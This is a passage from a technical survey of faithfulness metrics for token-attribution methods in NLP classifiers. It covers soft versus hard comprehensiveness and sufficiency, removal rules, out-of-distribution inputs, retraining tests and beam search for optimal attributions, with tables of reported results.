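| Text without "like" and "movie" (hard comprehensiveness) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only "like" and "movie" (hard sufficiency) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Embeddings masked more for higher scores (soft comprehensiveness) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
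| Embeddings kept more for higher scores (soft sufficiency) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The hard metrics cannot separate the two attributions, and both soft metrics rank A higher.

### What the test found

Zhao and Aletras used four datasets. Texts in SST and AG News average 18 and 36 tokens, and those in the other two are much longer. In Evidence Inference (363 tokens), a model reads the abstract of a medical trial and infers how a treatment compared with its alternative. MultiRC (305 tokens) is a reading-comprehension task recast as true-or-false questions. The classifiers were BERT and two related models, SciBERT and RoBERTa. The five attribution methods were attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, the input multiplied by its gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. Zhao and Aletras compared every method with a random attribution on every text, whereas Chan and colleagues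 had drawn a sample of pairs.

The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric, with ties again counted as failures.

| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
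| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft versions have higher averages, and Zhao and Aletras conclude that they are consistently more effective. In the text, they name two exceptions, soft comprehensiveness on AG News and soft sufficiency on MultiRC, but in their table the two datasets are the other way round. Soft comprehensiveness scores lower on MultiRC (0.406 against 0.434), and soft sufficiency scores lower on AG News (0.294 against 0.385).

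"Consistently" is also too strong. Zhao and Aletras's appendix gives 40 comparisons of a hard metric with its soft version, one for each combination of dataset, attribution method and metric. The soft version is ahead in 28, behind in 11 and level in one. Nine of the 11 losses fall in two groups, with soft comprehensiveness behind for all five methods on MultiRC and soft sufficiency behind for four of the five on AG News. Zhao and Aletras call the soft metrics more robust because the diagnosticity of these metrics varies less across attribution methods than that of the hard metrics, but it varies more than twice as much across datasets.

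### Why the hard metrics fall below one half

Three of the four averages in the table are below the chance level of 0.5, and the fourth is just above it. Yet Chan and colleagues had found scores above 0.70 for both hard metrics with BERT on SST and AG News. Zhao and Aletras also used BERT on those two datasets, but their scores are 32 to 34 points lower.

Text length does not explain the gap, which is just as wide on the two datasets with short texts. Chan and colleagues also got their highest BERT scores on IMDB, the dataset with the longest texts they used. The rescaling does not explain the gap either. Both attributions of a text are divided by the same N, so the division cannot change which one ranks higher, except when N is zero and the ratio is undefined.

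The choice of attribution methods probably explains part of the fall. Only integrated gradients appears in both studies, and the earlier one also included LIME and word omission, which the hard metrics tend to favour. But weak methods can explain only a fall towards 0.5, because a method no better than noise would still win half of the pairs that are not ties. Scores of 0.3 and 0.4 mean there were many ties or the random attributions won more often than the real ones.

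Clipping creates ties because two attributions both score zero if neither lowers the model's confidence. If the methods had won the untied pairs as often as in the earlier study, ties would have to make up 44% to 46% of all pairs to produce the new figures for SST and AG News. That seems too many, because the metrics average over five cut-offs, and a tie at zero comprehensiveness requires that neither attribution lowers the probability at any of them, even when half the words are removed.

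Zhao and Aletras also show attributions losing outright to a random one. They print the scores for three texts, which makes six comparisons under the hard metrics, and the random attribution wins four and loses two. In one of the texts, an abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLift's top fifth of the tokens repeats "aliskiren" several times and includes words such as "from" and "in", while the random selection is more varied. Zhao and Aletras suggest that this variety may sometimes make a random selection more informative. They picked the examples to illustrate such problems, so four in six is not a good estimate of how often a random attribution wins.

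A later paper by the same researchers, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), suggests that many of the losses were narrow. It tested the same five methods, with SST, AG News and MultiRC as its English data, and divided each method's score by that of a random attribution, so values above 1 are better than random. With BERT, the average ratio was 1.146 for hard sufficiency and 1.525 for hard comprehensiveness. These averages are compatible with the 2023 results, because a method that beats random scores by 0.5 on 40% of texts and loses by 0.05 on the rest has a clearly better average but a diagnosticity of only 0.4. The cut-offs differed between the studies, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Counting the ties in the 2023 data, or repeating the comparison without clipping, would show whether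 it is correct.

The case for the soft metrics depends on how common ties were under the hard ones. The soft metrics change every token, so the probability nearly always moves and ties should be rarer. If 27% of the pairs were ties under hard comprehensiveness, giving each half credit would raise its average from 0.394 to 0.529, which is the soft version's score. For sufficiency, 23% would be enough to match the soft version. If ties were rare, the soft metrics do rank the established methods above noise more often. But the hard metrics would then rank noise above those methods on most texts, so we could no longer safely assume that the established method is the more faithful one in nearly every pair.

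### How many words to remove

Zhao and Aletras also calculated diagnosticity separately for each number of words removed. As more words are removed, the hard scores rise but diagnosticity generally falls, though on SST and AG News it rises first. They explain that a large enough random selection is hard to beat because it also contains many useful words.

Part of this fall occurs because the random selection and the method's selection overlap more as the metric removes more words. When it removes half the words, the two selections share about half of their words. When it removes all of them, the two remaining texts are identical and every pair is a tie.

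Choosing a cut-off by looking for high scores can be misleading. On MultiRC, the normalised scores are higher when the selection is 30% of the text than when it is 20%, but the metrics distinguish methods from noise less well at 30%. Soft metrics don't need a cut-off because they use all the tokens at once.

### Beating random more often and being more faithful

DeepLift has the highest diagnosticity of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under hard comprehensiveness (0.372). These figures are the shares of texts on which DeepLift scored higher than random numbers, by any margin. They do not measure whether it is the most faithful method according to the soft metric, which is how Zhao and Aletras describe it. Another method could beat random numbers less often but by much more, and so have a better average score.

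DeepLift's lead also comes from a single dataset. On SST, it beat the random attribution on 56.2% of texts under soft comprehensiveness, while the other four methods did so on 39.4% to 40.7%. On the other three datasets combined, it ranks third of the five methods.

In the other results, soft comprehensiveness varied little between methods. All five methods scored between 0.640 and 0.658 on AG News, and between 0.615 and 0.638 on Evidence Inference. Hard comprehensiveness scores on AG News ranged from 0.314 to 0.512. Methods as different as attention and DeepLift are unlikely to score so similarly unless something they share, apart from their choice of words, affects the result.

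The overall size of the scores is one possible explanation. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 does not show which words matter, yet it gets a perfect score on both soft metrics. Soft sufficiency keeps every embedding whole, so the prediction does not change and the score is 1. Soft comprehensiveness blanks every embedding, which is the same as giving the model an empty text, so that score is also 1. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because larger scores should improve both soft metrics, but on AG News all five methods did well on soft comprehensiveness and badly on soft sufficiency.

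### Controlling how much of the text survives

The effect of size mattered more when researchers moved the soft metrics from classifiers to models that generate text. Zhao and Shan (2024) found in *ReAGent* that the probability of one next word out of a whole vocabulary was too sensitive to be useful. They replaced the drop in probability with the Hellinger distance, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words before and after masking and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use this version to evaluate a new attribution method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*.

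Huang and Chan (2026; Antoni Chan, not the Chan of the 2022 study), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, argue that the comparison is unfair because a token's score sets its chance of surviving, so the average score sets how much of the text survives. In their description, the random draw keeps or blanks a token's whole embedding, so they can count the words that each method is expected to keep. The table gives their results for the language model Llama on IMDB film reviews. Value zeroing blanks a token's representation inside the network and measures the effect. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

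| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

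Random numbers score higher than six established methods on soft sufficiency. The two attributions that keep the most words score highest, and the two that keep the fewest score lowest.

Huang and Chan fix this by keeping the same expected share of the text, π, for every attribution. They raise each score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that the new scores average π. In the example above, attribution A's scores average 0.40 and B's average 0.325. Raising B's scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 to the power 0.77 gives about 0.67, 0.59, 0.17 and 0.17, which also average 0.40. Huang and Chan then compute the soft metrics for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, which takes many forward passes, and summarise each method by the area under the resulting curve. They call the metrics π-Soft-NS, for sufficiency, and π-Soft-NC, for comprehensiveness.

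This adjustment removes the reward for high scores across the board, because an attribution that scores every token 0.99 now ends up with π for every token. It also loses some of the differences that soft metrics were meant to capture. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become identical to their squares, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, after the adjustment. Both sets rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in how sharply they separate them, which hard metrics also miss.

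Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the model on the masked text. Under dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights from the masked text, so a change in output can reflect both the lost words and the model's adjustment to losing them. This tests which words could be useful to the model. Under fixed routing, the model reuses its attention weights from the original text, so the change comes mainly from the lost content. This tests which words contributed in the original run.

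Huang and Chan tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on three classification and two text-generation datasets. With dynamic routing, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models. They scored 0.427 on Llama, compared with 0.459 to 0.505 for the methods, and 0.365 on Mistral, compared with 0.419 to 0.467. No method was clearly best. The control therefore corrects the odd result in the table, at least for averages. Huang and Chan do not report how often a method beats random scores on individual texts, so their figures cannot be compared with the diagnosticity of the earlier soft metrics.

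Comprehensiveness still separates methods from noise poorly. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.779, ahead of attention, Zhao and Shan's ReAGent, and value zeroing. On Mistral they averaged 0.499, level with integrated gradients and ahead of input × gradient and saliency. On both models, the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods put their top words in the wrong order.

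Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. Its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which scores are several times larger than on most other datasets. Without BoolQ, its average would rank fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLift. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many network layers it combines information from, for each dataset and model, by looking for the best results on the π-Soft metrics themselves.

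With fixed routing, Grad-ELLM stays first for comprehensiveness on Mistral but falls to seventh of the nine attributions on Llama, where value zeroing leads. For sufficiency, DeepLift leads on Llama and saliency leads on Mistral. So even with the amount of surviving text held constant, the best method still depends on the model, on whether the metric removes or keeps the important words, and on whether the model's attention can change when words are removed.

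## Tests that change how words are removed

A metric that removes words can delete them and close the gap, replace them with a padding or mask symbol, set their embeddings to zero, or substitute other words. If the metric measures faithfulness, its ranking of two attribution methods should not depend much on this choice. Critics doubt that such metrics meet this standard. They argue that a metric of this kind is itself an attribution method, so it gives higher scores to methods that resemble it. They also argue that a text with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response may have little to do with the removed words.

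### Removal metrics as attribution methods

A metric that removes only an attribution's top word and measures the fall in probability computes exactly the score that word omission would give that word. Ju and colleagues call this a "logic trap". They conclude that removal metrics measure how similar two methods are, not how faithful either is. If so, a method should score best when the metric alters the text in the same way the method does.

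They tested this prediction on three methods. The simplest is word omission, which they call leave-one-out. The second, input marginalisation or "Marg", comes from Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. It replaces the word with each likely alternative and averages the results. BERT, which learned to guess masked words during its pretraining, supplies the likelihoods:

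p(x without word i) = the sum, over candidate words w, of [ p(x with w in place i) × likelihood of w in place i ]

A word's score is the log-odds of the classifier's probability for the original text minus the log-odds of its average probability over the possible words in that position, weighted by their likelihood under BERT. The log-odds of p are log₂(p / (1 − p)). Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which their classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability to 0.890, which would give the comma a score of about 2.5. BERT's alternatives for that position include "a", with a likelihood of 0.009, and "not", with a likelihood of 0.002. The classifier's probability is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". If the comma itself takes the remaining likelihood of 0.989, the average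 is 0.978 and the comma's score is only about 0.07.

The third method, HEDGE, splits the text into smaller and smaller spans at the points where the parts interact least. It scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding symbols and measuring how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary.

Ju and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 (86.4% accuracy) and scored the three methods with metrics from the papers that introduced HEDGE and input marginalisation. The HEDGE metric deletes the top 20% of words and measures the drop in probability. The input marginalisation metric, from Kim and colleagues, replaces the top words one by one with words sampled from BERT's predictions, up to 20% of the text, and measures the area under the resulting probability curve. A smaller area is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall early. Ju and colleagues then swapped the removal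 rules between the two metrics and added a rule of their own to suit HEDGE.

| What the metric does | Summary | Better | Word omission | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | drop | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes the top words | area | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces the top words | drop | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces the top words | area | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
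| Pads the unimportant words | AOPC | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pads the unimportant words | AUC | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

The first four rows support the prediction. Word omission scores best under deletion and input marginalisation scores best under replacement, whether the summary is a drop or an area. One of the margins is narrow (0.391 against 0.378).

HEDGE's win is weaker evidence because the test it wins changes more than the removal rule. HEDGE comes last in all four tests that remove the top words and wins only when the metric blanks out the unimportant words instead. Like sufficiency, that test measures whether the important words are enough by themselves, and sufficiency can disagree with comprehensiveness even under a single removal rule. The values in the last two rows are also presumably the probability that remains, although Ju and colleagues define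 AOPC as a drop in probability. A drop of 0.978 after losing only unimportant words would be a terrible result.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found the same dependence on the removal rule with a BERT classifier on SST-2. They compared input marginalisation with three forms of word omission: deleting the word, setting it to zero and replacing it with the symbol for unknown words. When the metric deleted words, plain deletion had the best area of the four methods (0.424) and input marginalisation the worst (0.473). When the metric replaced words using BERT, input marginalisation was best (0.492) and plain deletion worst (0.507). Kim and colleagues had reported an advantage for input marginalisation, their own method, using only the replacement metric, and had not compared it with plain deletion.

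These experiments show that a researcher can influence a comparison by choosing the removal rule. A later paper, *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), goes further and describes such metrics as mainly computing the similarity between metric and method, which would make them worthless as measures of faithfulness. But similarity doesn't fully determine the scores. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, scored five methods on SST with a version of comprehensiveness that deletes words one after another until none remain. Word omission, which deletes words in the same way, came fourth with 0.509, behind integrated gradients (0.525), which deletes nothing, SHAP (0.612) and LIME (0.682). When a metric removes several words together, the effects of single deletions no longer determine the score.

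Zhou and Shah also show that the objection applies to far more than removal metrics. Any attribution method can become a metric, by scoring every other attribution on how close it is to that method's own:

score of attribution e on text x = − distance( e, the method's attribution of x )

Any attribution method can define a metric on which it always ranks first. Conversely, any metric defines an attribution method, the one that finds the best-scoring attribution for each text. Since every metric is equivalent to an attribution method in this way, the equivalence is not a defect in itself. A metric should be judged by whether it uses a good definition of what it means for a classifier to rely on a word.

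Removal rules may not all be equally bad. One weakness of input marginalisation is that it gives a word a score near zero when BERT can predict it from its neighbours, as happened with the comma. Pham and colleagues point out that this also happens to "hot" in "hot air balloons", however much the classifier relies on it. BERT guessed the missing word correctly in about 49%, 60% and 65% of cases on their three datasets, so the problem affects a large share of words. When they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time.

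### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Bastings and Filippova (2020) raise the other objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They note that deleting words is used both to produce attributions and to evaluate them. In either use, the probability may drop because the altered input is outside the training distribution rather than because an important word is missing. Kim and colleagues made the same point that year and designed input marginalisation to avoid the problem. They argue that neural networks tend to assign lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant tokens such as commas.

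The effect of removing words depends on the task and on what replaces them. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) gives the example of dependency parsing, in which a model maps a sentence's grammatical structure. Removing words changes that structure so drastically that the model may have no meaningful answer. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that, in text generation, replacing words with a fixed symbol favours attributions that pick words whose meaning is far from that symbol's.

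Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the most developed version of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They begin by rejecting the usual argument, made by Hooker and colleagues in work on image recognition, that unfamiliar inputs make it impossible to tell whether a model does worse because it lost information or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model there are no two causes to separate, since replacing the words is what changed the prediction. They argue that asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model, trained on different data.

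Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people expect to learn from an explanation. People expect a token attribution to reflect what the model has learned from its data about which words are evidence for which class, not the random numbers that set its initial weights or the designer's choice of settings. But a model's response to kinds of input that were absent from its training depends heavily on the initial weights and settings, because the training data did not determine that response. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they communicate something other than what people take them to mean. The same problem affects metrics that use such inputs.

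One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with the mask symbol and measures the change in the predicted probability. Every input then becomes the same single mask symbol, which the model never saw during this training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two training runs produce models that both give "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one happens to give the mask symbol 0.30 and the other 0.80. The score of "dull" would be 0.65 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

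Hase and colleagues then measured how far different removal rules take a classifier from familiar ground. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random under five rules:

- hiding the token from the model's attention, so that no other token draws on it
- putting the mask symbol in its place
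- deleting it
- setting its embedding to zero
- averaging over replacements that a language model suggests, as input marginalisation does

Every rule removes the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule. Accuracy stayed highest when tokens were hidden from attention or replaced with the mask symbol. The better of these two rules beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask symbol did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than hiding tokens from attention did. Averaging over suggested replacements, the rule meant to keep inputs natural, regularly scored more than 10 points below the best rule.

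Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is to the classifier, as the last result shows. When half of a film review is removed, a language model can fill the gaps with fluent words that express the opposite opinion. The classifier then gives the wrong answer because it has read an ordinary text with a different meaning. Zero embeddings have no meaning that could mislead the classifier in this way, so the experiment gives good grounds for avoiding them. It does not show that replacements suggested by a language model produce the least familiar inputs.

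### Retraining on masked texts

If the trouble is that the classifier has never seen masked texts, one answer is to train a new classifier on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text and added a step that they call recursive. With steps of 10%, their version runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every text.
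2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in every text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance on masked test texts.
4. Compute new attributions for the masked texts, and mask a further 10%, leaving the earlier masks in place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing is left.
6. Do the same with tokens masked at random, and compare the two performance curves.

If masking the words chosen by the attribution lowers a classifier's performance more than masking random words does, the attribution identified words that carry useful information. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the difference, because a separate classifier is trained for each kind of masking, on texts masked in the same way as its test texts.

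Step 4 makes the procedure recursive. The original procedure computes attributions only once, which can make a faithful attribution look unfaithful when a text is redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier may rely on "great" alone, so a faithful attribution would give the second sentence low scores. After "great" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "liked", and performance stays high even though the attribution was faithful. Recomputing the attributions lets the method mark "liked" as important in the next round.

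Madsen and colleagues tested the recursive procedure on an artificial problem with 16 input features, of which only four are informative, and those four all carry the same information. They used a linear model's weights as the attribution. The recursive procedure gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, which is the correct order, while the original procedure did worse. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that gradient saliency beat random masking.

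Retraining also has a flaw. The attributions explain the correct label, so the pattern of masks can leak it to the classifier. If a method marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the word is masked there but stays in positive reviews, in phrases such as "not bad at all". A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. In one question-answering task, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

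A more basic problem is that retraining replaces the classifier that needs explaining. Suppose that a deployed classifier relies only on the first sentence of each review, and an attribution correctly reports this. Once the test removes that sentence, a retrained classifier learns to use the second. The recursive procedure then computes attributions for the new classifier and may eventually give the attribution method a good score, but that score covers a series of classifiers that make predictions for different reasons. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a type of model on a task and cannot evaluate a specific model. Hase and colleagues add that it handles only large sets of attributions at once, so it cannot judge the explanation of a single prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a related approach, EVAL-X, which also runs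 the selected words through a model other than the original predictor.

Retraining can still serve as an independent check on comparisons that depend on the removal rule. Pham and colleagues used the original, one-pass form of retraining to compare word omission with input marginalisation. After they removed 10% of the words in SST-2 and retrained, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were chosen by word omission, 76.2% when chosen by input marginalisation and 89.2% when chosen at random. Both methods are clearly better than chance, but the gap between them is barely significant, and it occurs under deletion, the rule that favours word omission. The two methods did not differ significantly when they replaced the words using BERT, or when they removed 20% or 30% of the words.

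### Preparing the classifier for missing words

A third approach changes the original training so that a single classifier both does the task and handles missing words. Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a copy of each text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the different removal rules gave almost the same results. The largest remaining difference they report is 2.2 points, between hiding tokens from attention and zeroing their embeddings, when 80% of the tokens were removed.

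In masked fine-tuning, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask tokens in half of each batch, at rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, and leave the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, this did not lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, a classifier trained without this method did worse than one that always guesses the most common class.

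They also tested directly whether masked texts had become familiar to the classifier. The test records the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then checks whether the values for texts masked by an attribution fall within the same range. Masked texts passed consistently only if the classifier had undergone masked fine-tuning, and in a few datasets fully masked texts failed even then. They acknowledge that such a test can reject familiarity but never prove it.

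With the prepared classifier, the recursive test needs no retraining, but its results differ from those of retraining in size and sometimes in how they rank the attribution methods. On SST-2, both procedures rank integrated gradients first, plain gradients second and input × gradient third when all three use absolute scores. On the question-answering task bAbI-2, retraining puts integrated gradients last of the three, at 42.0 against 57.8 for plain gradients, whereas the prepared classifier puts it first, at 98.3 against 96.3, a lead well within the margin of error. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar warn that the comparison is imperfect, since the two procedures measure different models and only retraining leaks the label.

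Hase and colleagues give the best evidence on how much preparation changes the standard metrics. The table shows their SNLI results in percentage points. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same while the rest of the text varies.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, prepared model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, prepared model |
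|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

Lower sufficiency is better, so Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary model and loses to it on the prepared one. Such a large reversal is not typical. In seven of the ten comparisons, which cover five datasets and two metrics, the three methods rank in the same order on both kinds of model. LIME ranks first in nine of the ten on ordinary models and in all ten on prepared ones. Some of LIME's lead may come from the circularity that Ju and colleagues describe, because both LIME and the metrics in this study removed words by hiding them from attention.

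The scores changed more than the order. Comprehensiveness was lower on the prepared model in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. Hase and colleagues take such changes as a sign that strange inputs had distorted the scores of ordinary models. But the prepared classifier may also rely on more words. Training with most of the words missing may teach it cues that an ordinary classifier would ignore because "great" was always there, so losing a few top words would hurt it less. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and if the second is large, preparing the classifier changes the reasons for its predictions, which the metric is supposed to measure.

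Preparing a classifier, like retraining it, produces a different model, and attributions that are faithful to that model may not be faithful to the original. This is a drawback for anyone who has to explain a classifier that already exists. It does not matter to a developer who is willing to deploy the prepared classifier, because the model measured is the model in use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar present this as the main advantage of their approach over retraining.

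### When an unfamiliar input misleads

Shortened texts that look like nonsense to people are not a flaw in a faithfulness metric, because faithfulness concerns the classifier, which gives an output for any string of tokens. An unfamiliar input distorts a comparison between two attributions only if the classifier's response to it reflects something other than what it learned about the words, and if this affects one attribution more than the other.

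The comma in "clearly, great fun" shows how hard the first condition can be to judge. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.089 when a padding symbol replaced the comma, so a high score for the comma correctly describes how the classifier behaves when padding appears there. But the score is misleading about how the classifier uses commas, since replacing the comma with other ordinary words, such as "a", makes almost no difference. Shanklin and colleagues point out that faithfulness leaves open which comparisons count, and choosing a removal rule is one way to settle that.

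The effect of removing words depends heavily on how many are removed. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations) and 1.1 on MultiRC. The altered texts that LIME uses, which lose about half their words, lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points. Part of each drop comes from lost information, so these figures overstate the effect of the altered texts looking unusual to the classifier. That effect is probably small for metrics that remove one word at a time, such as single-token flip and the correlation metric. Sufficiency is the most exposed to it, because it may keep as little as 1% of a text. Zhao and Aletras designed their soft metrics partly to reduce this exposure.

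Faithfulness scores can also be higher on texts unfamiliar to the classifier, even when the attributions are no better. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested classifiers on texts from outside their training domain. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often rated the attributions as more faithful on these texts than on familiar ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras consider this misleading and recommend comparing every score with that of a random attribution.

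That recommendation partly answers the objection. A random attribution removes as many words as the one under test, so any reaction to missing words in general affects both. The 77% success rate that Chan and colleagues found for comprehensiveness with BERT must therefore come from which words the two attributions select. But a random baseline cannot rule out that real methods succeed by selecting the words whose absence is most disruptive, such as "not" or the only verb, regardless of how much the classifier uses them when they are present.

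Pham and colleagues tested whether more natural inputs lead to better attributions by using BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts, so that the classifier always received complete sentences. The attributions were slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME's in three versions of the retraining test, whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the words were removed. Filling the gaps did not improve word omission, which leaves only one gap at a time. It also did not bring LIME's attributions closer to the words that people had marked as important (an overlap of 0.317 against 0.319), but that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

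## Searching for the best possible score

Researchers can turn any faithfulness metric into an attribution method by searching for the best-scoring attribution for each text, then examine what that method produces. Zhou and Shah did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their results raise the question of why anyone who accepts these metrics should still use LIME or integrated gradients. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, used a similar search to find the highest and lowest possible scores for a particular classifier. Without those limits, it is hard to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.25 is good or bad.

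### Attributions that solve a metric

In Zhou and Shah's terms, an attribution e* solves a metric m on a text x if no other list of scores does better:

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e), for every list e with one number per token

They reverse the sign of metrics on which lower is better, such as sufficiency.

For two metrics, the solution is word omission, which researchers already use. It ranks highest the word whose deletion hurts the prediction most. If deleting any single word changes the predicted class, deleting that one should, so word omission solves single-token flip. It also solves deletion rank correlation, a version of the correlation metric that compares only the order of the scores with the order of the drops in the prediction. Word omission's scores are those drops, so it gets a correlation of 1, as it does on the original metric.

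The argument about single-token flip holds for two classes but not always for more. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to three classes. Deleting one word changes these to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and deleting another changes them to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. Word omission ranks the first word higher because deleting it lowers the first class's probability by 0.14 rather than 0.08, but only the second deletion changes the predicted class. Zhou and Shah tested a two-class task, where this problem cannot arise.

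Few people would conclude from its top score that word omission is the most faithful method. Zhou and Shah suggest that the metric may be at fault, since deleting any one word from a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful cannot change the decision. On the soft metrics, the best possible score goes to an attribution that gives every token a score of 1, which is even less useful because it ranks no word above another.

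### Beam search

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such ready-made solution, so Zhou and Shah search for one. Their versions of the metrics average over every possible number of words, from none to all, instead of a few percentages. They combine the two into a single target to maximize, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

The search is possible partly because the target is value-agnostic, meaning it depends only on how the attribution ranks the words and not on the size of their scores. A text of L words therefore has at most L! different results. For a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the data, that is still about 10¹⁷, which is too many to check one by one.

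The target is also additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms of which each depends only on the words ranked so far:

m(x, e) = the sum, for l from 0 to L, of h(x, the top l words of e)

The term for the top two words, for example, needs the classifier's output without those two words and its output on those two words alone. The order of the remaining words doesn't matter yet, so the search can score a half-finished ranking and drop it if it looks poor. Beam search does this with a fixed number of rankings, the beam size B:

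1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking in the beam by one place, making a separate copy for each word that it does not yet contain.
3. Compute the sum so far for each copy and keep the best B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings contain every word, then return the best one.

The three-word review "great superb film" shows why the beam size matters. The classifier in the earlier example gave the full review a probability of 0.94, with 0.92 for "superb film", 0.79 for "great superb", 0.72 for "great" and 0.41 for "film". Suppose it also gives 0.91 to "great film", 0.74 to "superb" and 0.50 to an empty text. The table shows the drops in probability that count towards comprehensiveness for each order of removing the words.

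| Order of removal | Drop after one word | Drop after two words | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| film, superb | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| film, great | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| superb, great | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| superb, film | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| great, superb | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| great, film | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

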